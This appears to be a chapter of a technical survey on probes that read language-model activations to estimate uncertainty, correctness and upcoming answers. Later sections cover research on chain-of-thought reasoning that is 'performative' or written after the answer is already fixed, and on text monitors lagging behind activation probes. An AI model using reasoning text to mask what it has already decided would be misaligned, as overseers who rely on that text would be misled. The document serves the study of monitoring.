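A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

and training looks for the weights w and the constant b that give the lowest average cross-entropy loss. For one answer with the label y, the loss is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose w·h + b is 1.1, so p is 0.75. The loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29, if the answer was right and −ln 0.25, or 1.39, if it was wrong. Training changes w in proportion to (y − p)h. The factor y − p is 0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer changes w three times as much, in the opposite direction. Confident mistakes therefore change the probe most. If three in four answers with the same activations are right, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.75, which is why this loss can produce probabilities and not just a ranking.

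In practice the probe's probabilities are often inaccurate, partly because of overfitting. A vector may contain 4,000 numbers when there are only 800 training answers, and a linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. The usual precautions are to penalise large weights or to stop training once validation results stop improving, though these don't always matter much. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, saw at most mild overfitting after 1,000 passes through their training data.

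Class balancing can also make a probe's scores differ from the true probability that an answer is right. If 80% of the answers are right, a researcher may give the wrong answers more weight so that both classes count equally. The probe then behaves as if half of all answers were wrong. Multiplying its odds that an answer is right by 4, the true ratio of right to wrong answers, corrects this, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.8. Eusebi and colleagues balance the classes this way, which does no harm because they judge the probe only on how it ranks answers.

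Platt scaling is a more general correction. It takes the probe's raw score s and fits two numbers, a and c, so that σ(as + c) matches the results on held-out answers. It doesn't change how the answers are ranked as long as a is positive.

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks on validation data, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The same mathematics applies to probes for uncertainty.

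### Pooling over tokens

An answer has many tokens, and a linear probe needs a single vector. It can use the last token's activations or the mean over all the tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to count. In its simplest form it has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

s = Σ aⱼ (v·hⱼ) + b, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(q·hₖ)

The weights aⱼ add up to 1. Suppose an answer has three tokens, for which q·h is 0, 0 and 2, and v·h is −1, −1 and 2. The weights are then 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so if b is 0, the score is 1.36 and the probability is 0.80. A plain mean of the v·h values would give a score of 0 and a probability of 0.50.

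An attention probe's result depends on its random starting values, unlike that of a linear probe, whose loss has no local minima where training could get stuck. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains three attention probes from different starts and averages their scores. Attention probes also need enough examples of the rarer class. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which monitors models for safety, they did consistently worse than a mean-pooled linear probe when the classes were unbalanced. If wrong answers are rare, the probe has few examples from which to learn which tokens indicate them.

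Pooling activations across tokens may help because the last token's vector holds only a compressed and filtered version of what came before. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling can recover information that no single position keeps. Whether it helps seems to depend on where the information is. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that truthfulness probes did worse when they averaged over an answer's tokens than when they read only the last one. For the sentiment of a review, which is spread over the whole text, averaging made no significant difference. Using the highest-scoring token was worse than using the last token in every comparison.

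For short answers, the last token is a sensible place to start. Pooling is needed when the evidence could be anywhere in a long text, such as an invented date in the middle of a paragraph. But in long texts, an attention probe can spread its weight over too many irrelevant tokens. If one token has a q·h of 5 and all the others have 0, that token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 50 tokens but only about 1.5% in one of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes trained on short prompts produced too many false positives on long ones. They addressed this by replacing the weighted average with the maximum over tokens, or over short windows of tokens.

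### Which features to give the probe

Researchers have proposed many features, or sets of numbers computed from the model's internal state, to use as the vector h in place of a layer's activations. They usually change the training data or the probe at the same time, so their results are hard to compare. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of feature under matched conditions, using five open models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of trivia, science, common-sense and yes-no questions. Most of the datasets had 1,000 examples. For each kind of feature, a linear probe predicted whether the model's short answer was right.

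The simplest features are the activations themselves, taken at the last token or averaged over tokens. They might track uncertainty because they contain what the model has computed about the question so far, including any sign that it failed to recall a fact.

Attention features record where the model's attention heads look. A head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens, giving each a weight. The lookback ratio is, for each head,

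average weight on the question's tokens ÷ (average weight on the question's tokens + average weight on the answer's earlier tokens)

A low ratio means the head attends mostly to what the model has already written, which might be more common when the model is making something up. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this feature has 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as one activation vector.

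Output features summarise the probabilities of the next token, for example by their entropy or ten largest values. They track uncertainty because a model that is uncertain between answers spreads its probability across them. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) suggest using logits, the raw scores from which the model computes these probabilities. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, so the conversion discards their overall size, which may reflect how strong the evidence was. Zhu and colleagues report strong results for a score based on the largest logits. Energy, another summary of the logits, did poorly in the comparison by Srey and colleagues, with an average AUROC of 0.56.

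| Feature | Contents | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activations | Average over all tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.227 |
| Lookback ratio | One number per attention head | 0.824 | 0.208 |
| Last-token activations | Final layer only | 0.819 | 0.216 |
| Recent attention | Each head's weight on the two previous tokens | 0.812 | 0.216 |
| Activations from all layers | Token averages, joined end to end | 0.809 | 0.268 |
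| Internal variance | Two measures of disagreement between layers, plus entropy | 0.756 | 0.154 |
| Top ten probabilities | Averaged over the answer | 0.753 | 0.185 |
| Density | Distance from the activations of right answers, by layer | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Entropy | One number | 0.583 | 0.326 |
| Chain-of-embedding | One number for the path across layers | 0.551 | 0.287 |

The figures are averages over all the datasets and models, and the differences among the top few features are too small to matter. Keeping every layer's activations was no better than averaging them. Adding the average probability of the top token to the attention feature raised the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.820, which suggests that output probabilities contain a little information that attention lacks. More complex probes, with a hidden layer or convolutions, improved results for the weak features but did little for the strong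 ones.

A probe with only one number as input learns little more than whether a high value means "right" or "wrong", and Srey and colleagues found that this direction could change from one training set to another. An average AUROC near 0.5 may therefore combine useful probes with reversed ones. On their own, the two measures of disagreement between layers scored 0.515 and 0.529, and entropy scored 0.583, but a probe using all three scored 0.756.

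None of these probes was well calibrated (the lowest ECE was 0.154), so the calibration step is worth doing. The ranking of the features changes on new kinds of question, because compressed features such as internal variance generalize better than raw activations.

### The path across layers

A probe on one layer sees where the activations ended up but not how they got there. Several groups have tried to use the route. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the activations over an answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a chain of vectors from h₀ to h_L. For each step between neighbouring layers they measure how far the vector moved and how much it turned. The simpler of their two scores averages

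(length of the step ÷ distance from h₀ to h_L) − (angle of the step ÷ angle between h₀ and h_L)

over all the layers. It is high when the path makes long detours but turns little at each step. On Qwen2-7B, right answers had longer paths and smaller turns than wrong ones. The researchers compare this with people, who think more deliberately when they get things right, but the analogy doesn't explain why it should hold for a network.

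The method is attractive because it needs no labels or training. Across seven models, a second version of the score had an average AUROC of 0.75 on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for the best of ten other label-free methods. On tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading, its average was 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.55 to 0.59. These gains are useful, but the other methods were weak. The simple version's AUROC also fell to 0.38 for Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, which is worse than guessing, so detours don't reliably indicate right answers.

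In the comparison by Srey and colleagues, the two versions averaged only 0.55 and 0.53. The unstable direction of single-number probes may explain part of the drop. Shorter outputs may also contribute, since Srey and colleagues asked for the final answer only, while Wang and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning. A path averaged over a few tokens could be noisier.

Eusebi and colleagues record more of how the activations change from layer to layer. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which adds a vector to the running total. The researchers record these updates at the last token of a multiple-choice question and describe them with eleven formulas per layer, two of which give identical values. One formula measures the size of a layer's update relative to the average, and another measures the angle between an update and the sum of the earlier ones. A third divides the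 length of the summed updates by the sum of their individual lengths. For two updates of lengths 3 and 4, this gives 1.0 if they point in the same direction, 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, if they are at right angles, and 0.14 if they point in opposite directions. A low value means that the updates largely cancel out, which might indicate conflicting evidence.

The probe's inputs are these numbers and the product of each with the probability of the chosen option. A 40-layer model has 800 inputs, and a penalty during training sets many of their weights to zero. The probe was evaluated by the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. This is computed by accepting answers from most to least confident, recording the error rate among those accepted so far after each one, and averaging these rates. If four answers come out right, right, wrong and right, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the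 average is 0.15.

The trajectory probe beat the probability of the chosen option in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gains were largest where that probability was least informative. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the measure fell from 0.505 with the probability to 0.287 with the probe.

In 24 of the 45 cases, the trajectory probe matched or beat a non-linear probe trained on the raw activations of every layer. But it did worse at spotting false summaries with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.211 against 0.130, so the eleven formulas clearly miss some useful information in the activations. They do give some idea of how errors arise. In Qwen2.5-14B, errors on the summaries coincided with unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network that were inconsistent with the earlier ones, while errors in reading comprehension showed no such pattern. Each probe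 was fitted to one model and one task.

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also model how activations change across layers as the model writes an answer. They report better separation of right and wrong answers than methods based on output probabilities or repeated samples. A linear probe on ordinary activations is a harder baseline to beat, and so far there is only weak evidence that features based on changes across layers outperform it within a single benchmark.

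### How many labels, and who makes them

Srey and colleagues varied the number of labelled answers used to train probes on Qwen3-8B. The probes improved quickly at first, became useful at around 128 to 256 answers, and improved only modestly after that. One person can label that many in a day, so it makes sense to label them carefully.

A common shortcut is to count an answer as right if it shares enough words with the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the reply's six words matches. The usual version of ROUGE-L, a standard overlap score, is then 0.29, so a cut-off of 0.5 would label this right answer as wrong.

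To see how often ROUGE-L mislabels answers, Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 answers from each of three datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ROUGE-L labels agreed with the person only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a language model acting as judge. The figures were 85% and 98% on TriviaQA, and 95% and 97% on PopQA. Probes trained on the judge's labels also had the highest AUROC. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because it also supplied the test labels, but its close agreement with the human checks suggests that the advantage is real.

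Overlap labels that mark long answers as wrong can also teach a probe to detect length instead of correctness, and the probe will still score well on test data with the same fault. Srey and colleagues cite a finding by Santilli and colleagues that such length effects distorted comparisons between uncertainty methods.

Judge models can also make mistakes. When Srey and colleagues used the same Gemini model on claims from long passages about books, it marked every claim in the checked sample as true, so they switched to another judge for that material. It is therefore worth repeating the check against about a hundred human labels for each new kind of text.

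A probe can also be trained without an answer key. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers, groups those that are compatible in meaning, and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. The label is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Cross-entropy works unchanged with fractional labels. For a label of 0.7, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. On questions like those in training, a probe trained with these labels for Qwen2.5-32B had a Brier score comparable to that of a probe trained on correctness. Because the labels come from the model itself, a wrong answer still gets a high label if the model gives it a high probability.

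### Prompts that ask for reasoning

The prompt also affects how well a probe works, because it changes the activations. Srey and colleagues compared three instructions on multiple-choice questions: give only the answer, write one sentence of reasoning first, or think step by step. Reasoning didn't lower accuracy on the questions, but the probes generally did worst with the single sentence of reasoning. They did better with step-by-step reasoning, though usually still not as well as with direct answers.

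Their explanation is that one-sentence justifications are formulaic and add little about whether the answer is right, while longer reasoning adds relevant content but can also dilute it when the features are averaged over tokens. They tested for dilution by averaging over only the reasoning tokens or only the answer tokens. Using the answer alone helped some activation features but badly hurt several features based on probabilities, so dilution can't fully explain the results. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning improved both Gemma 3 12B's accuracy and the performance of its probes. Asking for a direct answer is the simpler default for short factual questions, but it would make little sense when the model needs to work something out.

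### Too few errors to learn from

A correctness probe needs wrong answers to train on, and strong models give fewer of them. If a model gets 99% of 1,000 questions right, the probe has only ten errors to learn from. If it gets all of them right, every label is 1, the loss keeps falling as b rises, and no example shows which activations should lower the score. Harder questions would help, but they are expensive to write and don't stay hard. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) notes that leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

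A probe trained only on questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly had a Brier score of 0.743 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions of which the model gets about a quarter right. Always predicting 100% would score about 0.75, so the probe's probabilities were useless. Its AUROC was still 0.674, perhaps because the probe gives somewhat lower scores to activations unlike those of easy questions.

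One way to train a probe is to damage a copy of the model so that it makes mistakes on easy questions, then train the probe to predict from the copy's activations whether its answers are right. Researchers can then use the probe on the original model without changing that model's answers. The method works only if the copy's activations when it makes mistakes resemble the original model's activations when it makes its own.

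The researchers damaged the copy in two ways. Dropout sets a random fraction of the values in the attention layers to zero. Unlearning trains the model for 600 to 1,000 steps to make its correct answers to science questions less likely. Too little damage produces no errors, while too much makes the copy's activations unlike the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4% and 0.49 at 24%. Because they assumed hard questions were unavailable, they chose the amount of damage at which the probe's predictions on easy questions varied most.

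The training set had 1,000 easy questions, on which all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B) were more than 90% accurate. An ordinary probe trained on the undamaged model still had some real errors to learn from, so it was a fairer baseline than a probe trained only on right answers. The tests used GPQA and the science and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, with probes that read the activations either before or after the answer, giving 12 comparisons across the three models. Dropout gave a better Brier score than the ordinary probe in 11 comparisons, and unlearning did in 10.

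Most of the gain was in calibration. For Llama on GPQA, with the probe applied after the answer, dropout cut the ECE from 0.551 to 0.179 and the Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227, but the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624. Dropout lowered the AUROC in six of the 12 comparisons, and unlearning raised it in only four. The probes mainly learned to give lower confidence scores and didn't get better at picking out the wrong answers.

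Llama got 24.7% of the GPQA questions right, and predicting 0.247 for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.186, better than the dropout probe's. The same calculation for the other cases shows that either form of damage beat such a constant in only two of the 12. The method still has some use, because nobody would know the right constant before seeing the hard questions. But anyone who can get even a small sample of hard questions with known answers should probably use it to calibrate an ordinary probe first.

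Ambiguous questions could serve as substitute training data, since they are easy to find and even a strong model can't settle them. Hager and colleagues tried this with 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. The Brier score improved in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but for Llama on GPQA the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.435, below chance. Recognising that a question is ambiguous evidently differs from recognising that the model lacks the answer.

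Artificial uncertainty can also make a probe assign too little confidence to answers to easy questions, which may be most of the questions a strong model gets. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six comparisons, in one case from 0.026 to 0.119. Unlearning matched or improved on the ordinary probe in five of the six. It takes more computation than dropout and helped less on the hard questions, but it is the safer choice when hard questions are rare.

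## Reading uncertainty before an answer and during reasoning

A model computes activations at every token, so a probe can estimate the model's confidence at any point between the end of the question and the end of the reply. Later estimates can use more information, but the model has done more computation by then. If confidence is low before the model starts writing, an operator can send the question to a stronger model with little computation wasted. If it is low after a long solution, the operator can only issue a warning or request a second attempt.

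| Moment | What is new in the activations | What probes have predicted | Text generated so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the question | The question, and anything the model has recalled about it | Whether the answer will be right, or which answer the model will give | None |
| Partway through reasoning | The reasoning so far | The same two things | Part of the reasoning |
| After each step | The step just written | Whether that step is correct | Everything up to that step |
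| After the answer | The answer itself | Whether the answer is right | All of it |

Predicting which answer a model will give is a different task from predicting whether it will be right.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked whether a probe trained on trivia could predict whether a model would correctly answer other kinds of questions. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the activations at the last token of each question. Each model then answered at temperature zero, after seeing three worked examples.

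Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The score of a new question is

(h − m)·w ÷ ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and a question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The second number doesn't affect the score, because the two averages don't differ there.

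This method has no weights to tune, so it needs little data. About 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as all 48,540. The researchers set aside 10,000 other trivia questions to choose a layer for each model. Early layers did poorly, and the AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

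They compared the probe with two baselines. One was the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the model stated when asked. The other was a classifier whose only input was an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. This classifier can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models, with the probe and the classifier both trained on trivia.

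| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

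On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good probe score there is weak evidence that the activations contain anything beyond what the question's wording reveals. The other datasets provide better evidence, because the text classifier did much worse on them while the probe mostly still did well. Knowing which trivia topics a model is bad at doesn't help predict its mistakes in arithmetic, so the probe must be detecting something more general.

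There were exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence ranked its arithmetic answers better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84), and the text classifier did better than the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals.

The ranking also transferred better than the threshold between "right" and "wrong". For Ministral 8B on the city questions, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84. But with the threshold chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of the answers correctly, compared with 77% for a probe trained on city questions. A probe moved to new material will probably need a new threshold.

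Some of the models occasionally replied that they didn't know, although the prompt strongly encouraged an answer. The researchers counted these replies as wrong during training, so low scores were expected, but these questions scored consistently lower than those the models answered incorrectly. The direction may therefore track something close to what makes a model decline to answer, though the experiment shows only a correlation.

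Directions learned from trivia also transferred best among the six training sets. Directions learned from the narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that each partly captured cues specific to its own questions. Kossen and colleagues' probes for semantic entropy also worked on activations from the end of the question.

### Predicting whether a chain of thought will succeed

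The failure on word problems supports only narrow conclusions. The direction came from trivia questions, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, which suggests that they answered with little or no written working. When the researchers trained the probe on the word problems themselves, its accuracy rose from 50%, apparently chance, to between 65% and 67%. The activations therefore contain some information about success on these problems that the trivia direction misses.

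Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes on mathematics from the start and let the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, reason in text. They used three problem sets: AQuA (algebra with multiple-choice options), olympiad problems, and Chinese school exercises. Each had 10,000 solutions for training and 1,000 for testing. Half the solutions in each set were correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. They also trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the words alone, as a baseline.

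Before either model had written a token, the probes were right 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 54% to 69% for BERT. The probes were more accurate in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gap could be due to chance. At least on the olympiad problems and school exercises, most of what the probes predict can also be predicted from the text of the problem.

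Afzal and colleagues then repeated the test after each further 10% of the solution. The probe's performance for Llama hardly changed on the olympiad problems (76.4% before the solution and 75.9% at its end) or on the school exercises (69.1% and 70.9%), but it rose from 60.0% to 69.4% on AQuA. The largest gain was on Mistral's AQuA solutions, from 64.7% to 80.2%, though almost all of it came at the end. Between 60% and 90% of the way through those solutions, BERT did slightly better than the probe. Mistral's failed solutions often include a statement that none of the options fits, which a text classifier can learn to detect.

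A probe may do well very early in the reasoning simply by detecting how hard the problem is. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B solve 1,500 competition problems, half easy and half hard. A linear probe on the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. A baseline that combined next-token entropy with the length of the text so far never exceeded 0.59.

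Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a score based only on the easy or hard label would already have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC within each group is therefore a fairer measure. After four tokens, it was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so the probe does predict more than the difficulty label. Four tokens of reasoning add little to the question, so the result is probably best read as another prediction from the question.

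David also stopped every solution at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. An unfinished solution may contain no final answer, so the probe could have partly learned which problems need long solutions rather than which ones the model can't solve.

The entropy baseline was weak too. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) treated uncertainty as a curve over the whole chain of thought, using three measures computed at each token. The first two are the entropy of the next-token probabilities and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. The third estimates how sensitive p is to small changes in the model's weights. They summarised each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. They then used these features in a simple classifier to predict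 whether the final answer was right.

On GSM8K, the best classifier for each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81. Uncertainty fell more steeply but less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. The two measures based on probabilities accounted for most of the classifiers' performance, with an AUROC of up to 0.78 on their own. In the best case, the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of 0.80, although 300 tokens can be most of the solution to a school word problem. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, AUROC ranged from chance to 0.80.

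These numbers show that the entropy of a single token is too easy a baseline, and that a probe on reasoning text should have to outperform predictions based on the shape of the whole entropy curve. They don't establish that output probabilities perform as well as a probe, because the models and problems here differ from David's.

### Answers that can be read before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to predict which answer a model would give, whereas the probes described so far predict success. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by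 step:", and they probed the activations at that final colon. They used the same difference-of-means method, with one average for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and one for those it answered "no".

| Task | AUROC for the final answer, across five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

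Logical deduction was also the task where writing out the reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B got 65% of these questions right without a chain of thought and 90% with one. This fits the idea that the model works out such answers while it writes, so there is less to read from its activations beforehand.

On the other tasks, the early signal looks more like a default than a final decision. The model seems to keep its early answer unless the reasoning supports a different one. When Cox and colleagues replaced a correct chain of thought with an ellipsis, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed their answers on 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions, even though the probe was almost perfect on that task.

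The probe may also detect a concept that implies the answer, rather than a decision. If a model represents "impossible" at the end of a question about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, the probe can predict the answer from that concept alone. Cox and colleagues favour this interpretation. They didn't test how well a text classifier would do, so it's unclear how much of the prediction requires the model's activations.

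They also tried to change answers by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations as the model writes. Adding the probe's direction flipped answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to that direction. In one case, the model had correctly labeled a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw as implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and labeled the sentence plausible. In a sample of 200 wrong answers produced this way, a language model used as a grader classified 47 as following from false premises, 40 as having true premises that didn't support the answer, and 108 as having both faults.

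These results show that the direction can influence answers, but they don't show at what point it does so. The researchers added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those where the model outputs its answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of "yes" or "no".

The results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other three tasks, and steering had almost no effect. Training a model to use its chain of thought may reduce how much information about the answer its activations contain at the start of reasoning.

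### Following the answer through the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways.

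- An attention probe weighted the activations of all the tokens so far and gave a probability for each of the four options. The researchers trained it on randomly chosen prefixes of the reasoning, so that it would work at any length.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning short, inserted the opening of a final answer, and took the model's own probabilities for the four letters.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named the option the model was heading for or replied "N/A". Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

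Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the attention probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time, while a linear probe on a single token did so 32% of the time, where chance is about 28%. The linear probe probably did worse because most tokens don't encode the answer. Cox and colleagues could use a linear probe because they always read the same token, the colon at the end of the prompt.

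The researchers also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28%. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out information and doesn't work out the answer itself. The control is weak because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so any probe would fail. Forced answering is more convincing, since it gave similar results without a probe.

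On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were both highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and averaged

|slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

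Suppose the probe's accuracy rises in a straight line from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole chain, and the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the measure is 0.50.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
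| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in text even though its answer can already be decoded from its activations. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the model's eventual answer. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change.

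The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure on GPQA-Diamond is about half its figure on MMLU-Redux. Model size had a related effect on MMLU-Redux, where a probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's final answer early, but started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large model can answer from memory.

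It is less certain how much of this reasoning is "performative". A low value means only that the two accuracies rise at the same rate, so the probe could be ahead throughout. The monitor's accuracy was also bound to start low, because the early text contains no sign of a conclusion and the monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" in that case. The monitor is therefore a fair test of what the text has revealed, but a poor baseline for how predictable the answer is. On an easy question, another capable model could predict DeepSeek-R1's choice just by solving the problem. Reasoning can also be a useful check even when it confirms a first guess, because such checks sometimes overturn the guess.

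Forced answering can also be unreliable, because a model may respond badly to the interruption. Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama-3.1-8B after 99% of a solution and asked for the answer in two or three words. Its reply matched the finished solution's answer for 88 of 100 school exercises, but for only 57 of 100 olympiad problems. Some of the apparent uncertainty partway through a chain of thought may therefore come from forced answering itself. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern, with forced answering less accurate than the probe.

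In these experiments, the probe's confidence is the probability that the model will end up choosing a given option, whether or not that option is right. An operator can use it to stop reasoning early when more reasoning is unlikely to change the answer, as Boppana and colleagues did, but not to decide whether to trust the answer.

### Changes of mind in the text

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". These phrases would be a poor guide to a model's uncertainty if it wrote them just as often when its answer was already settled. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the reconsiderations, sudden realisations, and explicit corrections of earlier steps in each chain. They then separated the chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 chains met this condition.

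| Turning points per step | Confident throughout | All other chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Turning points were about twice as common when the probe was less confident. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one every 50 steps in its most confident chains and one every 22 steps in the others. The abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts overstates this difference. Harder questions could produce both lower confidence and more turning points without either causing the other.

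If the probe's output were closely linked to the written reasoning, the two should change at about the same time. In one of DeepSeek-R1's chains, about what a line of Python prints, the probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe's output changed together. To see whether this was typical, the researchers looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability between one step and the next, and checked for turning points in the text within ten steps.

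On MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump for DeepSeek-R1, and for GPT-OSS they appeared in 59% of the windows after a jump and 35% of the others. Neither pattern held on GPQA-Diamond, where for GPT-OSS they were less common after a jump. Changing the length of the window or the size of the jump also changed the results substantially. A phrase such as "Wait" is therefore some evidence that a chain of thought contains real uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show where the uncertainty occurs.

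### Checking each step

A chain of thought can also go wrong at an identifiable step, and finding that step is useful even when the final answer is unknown. The usual tool is a process reward model, a separate language model that scores each step of a solution. Training one is expensive. A common way to label a step for training is to have a model finish the solution many times from that point and count how often it reaches the right answer, which works only where someone can check the answer.

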